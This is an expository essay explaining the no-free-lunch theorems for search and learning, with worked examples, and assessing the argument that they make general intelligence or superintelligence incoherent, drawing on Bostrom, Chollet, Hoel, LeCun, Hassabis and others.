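# No-free-lunch theorems, universal intelligence measures and the coherence of superintelligence

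## The claim in dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system whose mental abilities far exceed those of any human across nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some AI researchers argue that the idea is undermined by the no-free-lunch theorems, the best-known of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, no algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. These researchers infer that general intelligence is an incoherent idea. If they are right, superintelligence seems incoherent too, since no system could far outdo humans in general if all systems perform equally well across all problems. Their opponents reply that an intelligent system only has to handle tasks that arise in the actual world. The dispute is over whether the theorems show that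 superintelligence is impossible.

Part of the dispute is about words. On the sceptical side, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people constantly invoke artificial general intelligence (AGI) but rarely define it. People also rarely define "task", "everything" and above all "general", so it helps to settle what each can mean before looking at any theorem.

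### Bostrom's definition

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition is widely quoted, and Fitch used it as the starting point of an interview with Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*. Bostrom's book also quotes an earlier description by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

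Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. Wilks (2019), in a sceptical lecture at Gresham College, quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, a looser one in which the superintelligence outperforms the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom himself concedes it is vague.

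All of these versions require breadth. Wilks's reason is that computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess, and nobody wants to call a pocket calculator superintelligent. Bostrom excludes the chess program Deep Fritz for the same reason. He also excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no single person can, but in his view they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

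His phrase "virtually all" allows exceptions, and some are unavoidable. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, treats a domain as a class of problems and requires a superintelligence to be either far better than every human or optimal in each cognitive domain. Optimal means that nothing could do better. He needs the second option because of games like noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no mind, however powerful, can beat a careful ten-year-old.

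The phrase "domains of interest" limits the tasks further. Bostrom's definition requires great performance only in domains that interest someone, not on every problem that mathematics permits. It also compares the system with humans, so the system need not outdo every other conceivable algorithm. The definition does not settle whose interest counts, but one remark in the book gives a hint. Bostrom writes that a very fast system that could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka would still qualify as a "speed superintelligence", because the abilities that matter are the core cognitive ones with economic or strategic significance.

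### Tasks, algorithms and averages

A *task* is a job plus a way of scoring how well it went. Driving from home to the office is a task if the score is the number of minutes on the road.

An *algorithm* is a procedure that a person or a machine can follow step by step without further judgement. For example, you can find a name in a printed phone book by opening the book in the middle, seeing which half must hold the name, and repeating with that half. This is fast because the book is in alphabetical order, and it would usually fail if the entries were in random order.

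Comparing two algorithms by their average performance over many tasks requires a weight for each task. Suppose a commuter can choose between a motorway, which takes 20 minutes on a clear day and 60 after an accident, and a back road, which always takes 30. If accidents happen one day in ten, the motorway averages 24 minutes (nine-tenths of 20 plus one-tenth of 60) and is faster than the back road. If they happen every other day, it averages 40 and is slower. Only the weights on clear days and accident days have changed. A set of tasks with a weight on each is a *task distribution*, and a claim that one method is better than another on average is meaningless unless the distribution is specified. The no-free-lunch theorems in their basic form use the distribution that gives every possible problem equal weight.

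*Inductive bias* is what a learner assumes about cases it has not yet seen. For example, a spam filter might learn from ten thousand messages that its owner sorted by hand, then receive a new message that matches none of them. The sorted messages alone do not determine where the new one goes, so the filter needs an assumption about how old cases bear on new ones, such as that messages with similar wording should be sorted the same way. A filter that instead used the minute of arrival could agree with the owner on all ten thousand messages and still put the new one in the other folder.

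Brains have inductive biases too. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes a thought experiment illustrating one of them, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun described in a 2019 conversation. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, where the visual wiring mostly connects fibres that lie near one another. LeCun imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a fixed random order. No information is lost, but he is certain that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. The brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the scene, and after the shuffle they no longer do.

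### Universal machines and short programs

Two further ideas come from the theory of computation. A washing machine runs only the dozen cycles its maker built in, while a phone runs any app its owner installs, including apps nobody had thought of when it was made. The phone is close to a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can carry out any program, and falls short only because its memory is finite while the ideal machine's is unlimited. Anything such a machine can produce by running some program is *computable*. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, had the ability to run any program in mind when he wrote that the potential of computers "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks".

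Universality of this sort guarantees only that a machine could do any computable task if it had the right program and enough time. A patient person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper can also carry out any program, very slowly. Universality does not guarantee that the machine is good at finding the right program, and most of what people call intelligence consists of that ability.

Universal machines also offer a way to measure simplicity. Someone describing a floor of 400 black and white tiles over the telephone needs only one sentence if the tiles form a chessboard pattern. If each tile was chosen by tossing a coin, the caller will almost certainly have to read out something close to the whole list of 400 colours. Similarly, the simpler an object is, the shorter the shortest program that produces it. The length of that program is called the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*, written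 K.

The length of the telephone call, however, depends on what the tiler already knows. If the trade has a name for an intricate Moorish pattern, the caller need only say the name, but a tiler who had never heard it would need a page of instructions. In the theory, the tiler's vocabulary corresponds to the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine chosen for measuring program length.

### Four scopes of the word "general"

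These ideas let us separate the ranges of tasks people mean when they call an intelligence general. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, distinguishes several of these ranges.

The widest scope is *every mathematically possible problem*. Suppose the spam filter asks ten yes-or-no questions about each message, such as whether it contains a link or whether the sender is in the address book. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a rule for sorting mail must label each set spam or not spam. That allows 2 to the power 1,024 different rules, a number with 309 digits. A handful are sensible, such as "spam if there is a link and the sender is unknown". Nearly all the rest are like the coin-toss floor, in that they have no description much shorter than the complete list of their labels. The no-free-lunch theorems cover this whole scope,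 and Chollet stresses that they also assume a uniform distribution over it, so each patternless rule counts exactly as much as each sensible one.

The next scope is *every computable environment*. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with an observation and a reward, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a market. It is computable if some program could generate its responses. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose this scope for their universal intelligence measure, Υ, which gives simpler environments more weight. All the spam rules fall within this scope too, because a program can print any finite list, so it differs from *every mathematically possible problem* largely in its weights. There are infinitely many programs, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one, so an average over all computable environments has to give some of them more weight than others.

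The scope *every task that could be tackled in our universe* is much narrower. Chollet calls competence over this range "universality" and distinguishes it from "any task at all" in the no-free-lunch sense. Our universe has particular laws of physics, which make it what he calls a specialised environment, and its tasks are not spread evenly over the mathematical possibilities. The scope still reaches well past human ability. Yampolskiy lists tasks that computers had already managed by 2020 and that unaided people cannot learn, including inferring a person's smoking status from an image of the retina and recovering a password from the sound of typing. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, which comes close to this scope.

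The last is *every task humans do or value*. Chollet uses the unqualified word "generality" only for competence over the tasks that fit within human experience, and he adds that it is general "only in a limited sense". He compares it with physical fitness. A very fit person will run, swim and climb well, and tests of these abilities will correlate, but they would not survive on the surface of Venus or in most other places in the universe.

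People can value tasks that they cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether they cover anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do, and the second category includes such tasks. For example, people would value a reliable forecast of next year's earthquakes, although nobody makes one. These tasks blur the boundary between *every task humans do or value* and *every task that could be tackled in our universe*. Bostrom's "domains of interest" fits most naturally under the first, but its scope widens if "interest" includes whatever any agent might some day care about.

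Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some definitions concern what a system can do straight away and others what it can learn to do, a distinction that applies at all of these scopes. Chollet bases his account of intelligence on learning because, he argues, a developer can produce skill at any one known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Bostrom's definition concerns performance. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had learning in mind when they objected to the claim that human intelligence is specialised. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they hold that the human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This claim assumes unlimited resources and covers something like *every computable environment*. A person could accept it and still doubt that any brain or machine performs well over the same range in a lifetime.

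## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems come in two main kinds. Search theorems apply to algorithms that look for a good option among many, and learning theorems apply to algorithms that use cases they have seen to predict new ones. Both kinds rest on a short counting argument.

### The theorem for search

Suppose a baker has a new oven with 20 temperature settings and 30 possible baking times, and wants to know which of the 600 combinations makes the best bread. The baker can judge a combination only by baking a loaf and scoring it from 1 to 10. A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next combination to try, given the scores so far. One well-known rule, hill climbing, tries combinations close to the current one and moves to the best of them.

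Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe any job of this kind with two finite sets. X is the set of options (here the 600 combinations), and Y is the set of possible values (the ten scores). A problem is a function f that assigns one value in Y to every option in X. There are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. The baker faces one of 10⁶⁰⁰ functions and does not know which.

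Run an algorithm a on a function f for m steps, and write down the m values it finds, in order. Call that list d. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m and any list d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the list d in its first m steps on f, and Σ_f is the sum over every possible function. If the algorithms use no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1, so each side of the equation is the number of functions on which its algorithm produces d. That number is the same for every algorithm. Any score that depends only on the list, such as the best value found in ten tries, therefore has the same average over all functions for every algorithm.

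For the baker, this means that, averaged over all possible functions, hill climbing does no better than picking combinations at random. It also does no better than hill descending, which moves towards worse bread at every step.

The result requires X and Y to be finite, which they always are on a digital computer. It also requires that the algorithm get no information about f except the values it has found. A route planner breaks this second condition if it abandons a route because the first half is already longer than the best complete route found so far, since it is using the lengths of partial routes.

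The theorem also assumes that an algorithm never visits the same option twice. Many real algorithms do, so Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct options that each one visits. Without this condition the averages would differ, because an algorithm that keeps repeating one option does worse than one that tries new ones. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) argues more formally that the theorem does not cover algorithms that revisit options.

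The theorem assumes that performance depends only on the values an algorithm finds. Wolpert and Macready excluded measures such as clock time, so an algorithm that takes a century to choose each point to evaluate ranks equally with one that takes a second. The theorem also gives every function equal weight. It covers algorithms that make random choices, and Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for problems that change during the search, averaged over every way they could change.

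### Three boxes

A much smaller case lets us check the theorem by hand. Each of three boxes in a row either holds a coin (1) or is empty (0), so 001 means that only the right-hand box holds a coin. The eight possible arrangements are the eight functions from {1, 2, 3} to {0, 1}. The aim is to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. This table gives the number of boxes a searcher opens, up to and including the first coin, for three different orders.

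| Arrangement | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 | Order 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never | never |
| 001 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has four 1s, two 2s, one 3 and one "never", and the other three orders would give the same counts. Whichever box the searcher opens first, it holds a coin in four of the eight arrangements. The next box holds a coin in two of the remaining four, and the last box holds a coin in one of the remaining two. If we leave out 000, the average is 11/7, or about 1.57 boxes, for every order.

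A rule that chooses the next box based on what was in the earlier ones would not help. The searcher sees only empty boxes until it finds the first coin, so any such rule opens boxes in a fixed order up to that point.

Igel and Toussaint give a general formula for these search times in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If exactly n of the |X| options are good, any algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) steps to find one, averaged over all the places the good options could be. For one coin in three boxes the average is 2 steps, and for two coins it is 4/3. If five of the baker's 600 combinations make perfect bread, every rule needs about 100 loaves on average to find one.

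The equality disappears once some arrangements are ruled out. Suppose the searcher learns that an empty box never stands to the right of a box with a coin. The remaining arrangements are 000, 001, 011 and 111, the non-decreasing functions. Opening boxes from the right finds a coin on the first try whenever there is one. Opening them from the left takes three, two and one tries in 001, 011 and 111, an average of two.

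Searching from the right is slower on the four arrangements that we threw out (010, 100, 101 and 110), taking eight tries in total compared with five from the left. Over all the arrangements with a coin, each order takes eleven tries in total.

### The proof by counting

Wolpert and Macready proved their theorem by induction on the number of steps. In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009), Rowe, Vose and Wright treat the result as a fact about symmetry, without using probability. Their version shows more clearly why the theorem is true, and for finite sets it is easy to state in words.

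If a deterministic algorithm runs until it has visited every option, it produces a list of |X| values for each function, and different functions always produce different lists. Suppose two functions f and g produce the same list. The algorithm starts at the same option on both, because it has no values yet to react to. It finds the same value there, so it goes on to the same second option, finds the same value again, and so on to the end. The two functions therefore have the same value at every option, which makes them the same function.

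There are as many possible lists as functions, since each is a choice of |X| values from Y. So if every function produces a different list, each list comes from exactly one function. Rowe and colleagues call the two halves of this argument the Uniqueness and Completeness theorems.

A list of m values is the beginning of |Y|^(|X| − m) complete lists, so exactly that many functions produce it, whichever algorithm is used. A randomized algorithm in effect chooses at random among deterministic algorithms, so its averages are the same as theirs.

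We can check this on the boxes with a rule in which the order of opening depends on what we find. We open box 2 first. If it holds a coin, we open box 1 and then box 3. Otherwise, we open box 3 and then box 1. Taking the arrangements in the table's order, this rule produces the lists 000, 010, 100, 101, 001, 011, 110 and 111. Each of the eight possible lists appears once, but in a different order.

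The reason, as Wolpert and Macready put it, is that summing over all functions breaks any link between an algorithm's past and future performance. When all eight arrangements are counted, finding two boxes empty doesn't help predict the third, which holds a coin in one of the two arrangements that remain. Likewise, a run of excellent loaves at 220 degrees wouldn't help the baker predict the score at 225 degrees, because each possible score there occurs in equally many of the functions that fit the loaves so far.

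### No algorithm dominates another

One algorithm *dominates* another over a set of problems if it does at least as well on every problem in the set and better on at least one. The theorem rules this out over the set of all functions, because a dominant algorithm would have a higher total score and the totals are equal. So an algorithm that beats random search on some functions must lose to it on others.

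The corollary holds only because the set is so large. On the four non-decreasing arrangements, searching from the right dominates searching from the left, since it is faster on 001 and 011 and ties on 000 and 111.

The totals are equal, but the numbers of wins need not be. Wolpert and Macready wrote in their first report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, that if A outperforms B on some functions, then "loosely speaking" there must be exactly as many on which B outperforms A. The qualifier is needed because, in the table, the order 2, 3, 1 beats the order 1, 2, 3 on three arrangements (001, 010 and 011) and loses on only two (100 and 101). Each win saves one box, while the losses are by two boxes on 100 and one on 101, so the totals are equal.

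The order 1, 2, 3 therefore beats its rival by two boxes in at least one case and never loses to it by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. They used another example with three options to prove that such distinctions exist, but said they did not know how common or how large they are. A searcher who most wants to avoid heavy defeats could have a reason to prefer one algorithm to another even though their averages are equal. This limits the claim that all algorithms are equal, but only narrowly, since it concerns how gains and losses are spread.

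### The theorem for learning

Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems for learning in 1996, the year before those for search. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) presents the learning theorems as a formal version of doubts about induction that go back at least to David Hume. A learning algorithm sees the outputs of an unknown function on some inputs and predicts its outputs on the others. Only the predictions for unseen inputs count, because a program can get the seen ones right by memorising them.

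*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version whose proof takes a few lines. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what it has seen, because each of the n − m unseen inputs can still take any of the k outputs. Fixing the output for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions have that output there. The number is the same for every output, so the data favour none of them.

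Even if the spam filter's owner has already sorted messages with 1,000 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, agree with every one of those decisions. For each of the other 24 sets, exactly half of these rules would mark messages with those answers as spam.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which the inputs and outputs are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that the function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to predict what it turns 0 into. The three observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, which divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers. Almost everybody would say 0, but every answer, including 0, is correct for the same number of functions, 19¹⁵ or about 15 quintillion.

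The obvious guess is f(x) = x. The formula f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated on a 19-hour clock where 18 is followed by 0, fits the data equally well, because one of the brackets is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At 0, however, it gives 9, while f(x) = x gives 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can't settle the choice between the two formulas by restricting ourselves to a small family of simple formulas, as a statistician might advise to avoid fitting accidents in the data. The formula f(x) = x belongs to the family of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members. The rival formula belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members. Each family contains exactly one formula that fits the three observations. The second family seems rigged to suit the data, and Ebtekar and colleagues did rig it, but the two cases are formally symmetrical. A preference for straight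 lines is an inductive bias, and it has to come from somewhere other than the three observations.

Two common ways of drawing conclusions from data fail for the same reason. A Bayesian statistician starts with a probability for every function and updates it as evidence arrives. If she gives every function the same probability to avoid bias, each possible value of f(0) still has probability 1/19 after the three observations. Another statistician might pick functions at random from those that fit the observations, test each one on new inputs, and discard those that fail. If the test uses two new inputs, one function in 361 will pass. But a function that passes is right on a third new input only one time in 19, no better than an untested function.

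Researchers often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*, which means hiding part of the data, training each method on the rest, and keeping the method that best predicts the hidden part. Wolpert compares this with keeping the method that predicts the hidden part worst. Both procedures are rules for turning data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both. Averaged over all functions, they do equally well on unseen inputs.

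Wolpert does not suggest that this is a reason to prefer the perverse scientist. He argues that cross-validation works because of some fact about which functions occur in practice, and he observes that nobody has managed to state this fact mathematically. He also thinks head-to-head distinctions between algorithms may one day justify cross-validation, though no result yet supports this.

The learning theorem has a condition on how we score errors, which the search theorem lacks. The count above treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If the penalty is instead the square of the distance between the guess and the truth, some guesses do better than others on average over all functions. In the example with numbers from 0 to 18, always guessing 9 for an unseen input gives an average penalty of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111. This advantage doesn't come from learning, since it is the same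 whatever the data are.

Ebtekar and colleagues also extend the count to learning from past tasks, treating each whole task as a single observation.

### Versions without an average

The theorems so far are about averages, so they depend on the weights. Other no-free-lunch results do not involve averages. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls the two kinds "measure-relative" and "absolute".

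The best-known absolute version, which Belot quotes from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is about the worst case. For tasks with two possible labels, every learner fails on some distribution of cases on which another learner succeeds. This doesn't imply that learners are equally good, because the theorem would still hold for a learner that failed on one strange task and succeeded on all the others.

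In a finite setting, the worst-case version follows from the count. Suppose a learner has to label inputs as 0 or 1, each input is equally likely, and the learner sees the labels of at most half of them before being tested. On an unseen input, half of the functions that fit the data disagree with its prediction, so its error there is one half when averaged over all functions. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its overall error is at least a quarter on average. Since an average cannot exceed every number in it, the learner's expected error is a quarter or more on at least one function. Another learner that always predicts according to that function makes no errors on it.

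This proof uses equal weights only as a tool, so one can accept its conclusion without believing that all functions are equally likely. The conclusion is much weaker than the original theorem, because it gives no information about how often a learner fails.

Belot's own results do address how often a learner succeeds, without using weights. His learners watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before it appears. In the simplest case, a learner succeeds if all its predictions are right from some point on. Whatever method it uses, it succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. It fails on uncountably many, which is a larger infinity.

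If a method makes no mistakes after the hundredth digit, its predictions fix every later digit, so the first hundred digits determine the whole sequence. The same is true for any other cut-off point, so a method can succeed on at most one sequence for each finite opening. We can number all the finite openings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that we cannot number all the endless sequences this way, so every method fails on some of them.

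Belot also considers a more forgiving test, in which a learner may make infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all its predictions shrinks to zero. Any method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so counting no longer separates the two groups. Belot instead uses a different notion of size, which he explains with a game. Two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits. One player wants the method to fail, and on each turn can add a block at least as long as everything before it, with every digit the opposite of what the method predicts. At the end of each of these blocks the method has been wrong at least half the time, so its share of mistakes cannot shrink to zero. Since this player can always win, Belot counts the successes as rare.

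The finite theorem is stronger than these results in one respect. It implies that no algorithm is better than any other, whereas in Belot's setting one method can be strictly better than another. Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who took an arbitrary learning machine and constructed a pattern that it could never learn, which can be done by making each digit the opposite of the machine's prediction. A second machine can predict this pattern until the data depart from it, and then copy the first machine. It learns everything the first one learns and this pattern as well, so it dominates the first machine. But the same construction works on the second machine and on each of its successors, so there is no best machine.

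### Exactly when the search theorem holds

The search theorem also holds for some sets smaller than the set of all functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search algorithms have the same average performance over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling which input gets which value, for any function in the set, always gives a function in the set. In the box example, shuffling means moving the contents between boxes. The set of 001, 010 and 100 is closed because moving the single coin always gives one of the three. The non-decreasing set is not closed because it contains 001 but not 010.

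Closure is enough because every closed set consists of whole groups of arrangements with the same number of coins, and the earlier proof works within each group. Shuffling never changes the number of coins, but it can turn 001 into any arrangement with one coin, so a closed set that contains one of these three arrangements contains all of them. An algorithm that opens all the boxes on one of these arrangements ends up with a list with one coin. Different arrangements give different lists, and there are exactly as many such lists as arrangements.

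The non-decreasing set shows why closure is necessary. A searcher who opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 finds "empty, empty, coin" on 001. A searcher who uses the order 1, 3, 2 would find that list only on 010, which is not in the set. If we award one point for exactly that list, only the first searcher can score on this set. The same construction works for any set that is missing a shuffled version of one of its members.

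However, nobody would choose to score a search this way. When a set is not closed, the theorem guarantees only that some way of scoring separates some pair of algorithms. The difference may be small, or may not matter to anyone.

Closed sets are rare, as Igel and Toussaint showed by counting them in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With three boxes there are four groups of arrangements, those with zero, one, two and three coins. A closed set includes or leaves out each group as a whole, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. The eight arrangements can form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets, so one in 17 is closed. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, or about one in 2,100, and with five boxes, 63 of more than four billion. In general, the number of groups is the number of ways to choose |X| things from |X| + |Y| − 1, which grows far more slowly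 than the number of functions.

This is suggestive, but it does not prove much about practical problems, since the problems people face are not sets of functions picked at random. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the closed sets might be a tiny minority and still be the ones that matter. They reply that most practical problems have a notion of neighbouring options and some limit on how sharply the value can change between neighbours.

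Turning the baker's oven up by one notch may change the bread a little, but it will not turn the best loaf into the worst. If a function obeys such a limit and has both very good and very bad scores, we can shuffle its scores so that the best and worst are one notch apart. The shuffled function breaks the limit and falls outside the set, so the set is not closed. The same happens if we limit the number of separate low points a function may have. I find this argument much more convincing than the count, because it uses a property that real problems plainly tend to have.

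Equal weights are not necessary either. In *Recent Results*, Igel and Toussaint allow any weight on any function and prove that all algorithms have the same average exactly when functions in the same group have the same weight. Different groups can have different weights. For example, the weights could be 0.4 for 000, 0.1 for each arrangement with one coin, 0.05 for each with two coins, and 0.15 for 111. Whichever order a searcher uses, the chance of finding the first coin is then 0.35 in the first box opened, 0.15 in the second and 0.1 in the third.

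A tiled floor meets this condition if the tiler tossed a biased coin for each tile, giving it a 30 per cent chance of being black regardless of the others. The probability of any particular pattern then depends only on how many black tiles it has. Someone looking for a black tile will do equally well on average whichever corner they start in and whichever path they follow.

If we now raise the weight on 001 to 0.12 and lower the weight on 100 to 0.08, the condition fails. The right-hand box then holds a coin with probability 0.37 and the left-hand box with probability 0.33, so a searcher should start on the right. Igel and Toussaint show that a weighting chosen at random has probability zero of meeting the condition exactly. But a weighting can miss the condition slightly, and then the algorithms differ only slightly in performance. *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch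 Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) shows that weightings that favour functions with short descriptions also break the condition.

Researchers are still studying the gap between the theorem's conditions and ordinary practice. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) examines when the theorem's average stops reflecting the results people report when they compare algorithms on benchmarks. The searches in the study are much like the ones in the table, in that the algorithms differ only in the order in which they try the options and the measure is how soon they reach the lowest value.

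Unequal weights make it possible for one algorithm to be better than another, but knowing that the weights are unequal is not enough to identify which one. According to Wolpert, people who dismiss the theorems because real problems are not all equally likely often overlook this. An algorithm's average performance is the sum, over all functions, of each function's weight times the algorithm's performance on it, so an algorithm does well if it performs best on the functions with the most weight. Wolpert and Macready call such an algorithm aligned with the distribution of problems, and they say that years of work on finding short routes through many cities have produced algorithms aligned with the maps that interest people.

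Wolpert shows that all algorithms still perform equally on average if we know that the weights are unequal but know nothing else about them. Here he averages over every possible weighting instead of over functions. In the box example, for every weighting that favours 001 over 100, a mirror-image weighting favours 100 over 001 by the same amount, so a searcher who knows only that some arrangements are more likely than others has no reason to start on the right.

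## The argument from no free lunch to the incoherence of superintelligence

The theorems are about algorithms and averages, so a sceptic who wants a conclusion about superintelligence has to add premises. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no algorithm performs better than any other.
2. A mind, human or artificial, is a problem-solving algorithm.
3. So no mind is better than another in general. It can only be better at some problems, and it pays by being worse at others.
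4. A superintelligence would have to be better than humans in general.
5. So no superintelligence can exist, and the idea of one is incoherent.

The people who have used the theorems against general intelligence seldom state all five steps, and they do not all reach the same conclusion.

### Chollet, Hoel and Richards

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published two years before *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued against the hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on. He wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this. In his view, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. An octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human.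 He inferred that improving an agent's brain alone could not raise its intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output indefinitely.

Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI slowly, and denied only that a single system could then advance rapidly by improving itself.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published his version of the argument in July 2017 and has since updated it in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He grants that the theorems cover every possibility regardless of how likely it is, so he prefers not to rely on the mathematics. He proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a system to one job makes it worse at others, which he applies to evolution, learning and engineering.

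Hoel illustrates this with an imaginary superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature already living there. It would need to stand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but evolution cannot produce it, because a mutation that helps in one environment often reduces fitness in another. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds. He says no single brain or network could play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels on a television screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and plan world domination. He concludes that superintelligence is impossible but not incoherent, since he accepts that it can be defined.

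Hoel's evidence from AI has aged badly, as he partly admits. He pointed to how hard it was to get a network trained on one task to do well on another, and to a comparison of simple game-playing programs in which none did well across all the games. In a later note he concedes that single AI agents now do well at several tasks without the separate modules he had in mind. He expects AI equal to humans within his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

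Blake Richards, who works on both neuroscience and AI, gave a more cautious version in a 2022 interview. He said that if AGI means a system that is good at literally anything, mathematics has ruled it out. But he added that the theorem covers bizarre tasks that nobody needs an AI to do, and that no proof covers the tasks people care about. For those tasks, his hunch was that systems would have a remarkably wide range, possibly wider than the human one, but that no single system would predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, design new materials and chat about your grandmother's visit. He based this on how networks at the time behaved in training. They transferred what they had learned to related tasks much better than to unrelated ones, and this was true even of Gato, which DeepMind had trained on many kinds of task. That pattern can change with the next generation of networks, so it gives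 much weaker support than a theorem would.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put the sceptical view bluntly. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers his public quarrel with Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he said humans play terribly because their brains lack the memory to look through many lines of play. This argument is about human brains and does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorems.

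Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the tasks it learns. But he argued that generality concerns what a system could learn in principle, which he takes to be anything computable, and he regards both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he said it was remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

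LeCun co-wrote the February 2026 paper quoted earlier, in which Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they are confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence, as they use the term, means acting intelligently in all computable environments. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use it, means being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say humans can do neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

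Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong, because a machine that can run any program cannot necessarily learn any pattern from examples. Putnam showed how to construct, for any learning program, a computable sequence on which all its predictions are wrong, however much time, memory or data it has. The learner could still run a program that generates the sequence if someone supplied one, so the claim is true if following instructions counts as learning.

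Goldfeder and colleagues' answer is correct, but it applies to far more than humans. If the spam filter from the first section asked 300 yes-or-no questions about each message instead of ten, a rule would have to label each of 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system could store an arbitrary rule of this kind, so people, data centres and any future superintelligence can all handle only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. We therefore cannot infer from the size of that fraction whether one of them could greatly outperform another on the rules that matter.

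### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues also propose three tests for any definition of the goal of AI research. The definition must be feasible, meaning that the goal is achievable at least in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality must describe something general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They examine seven well-known definitions and find that each fails.

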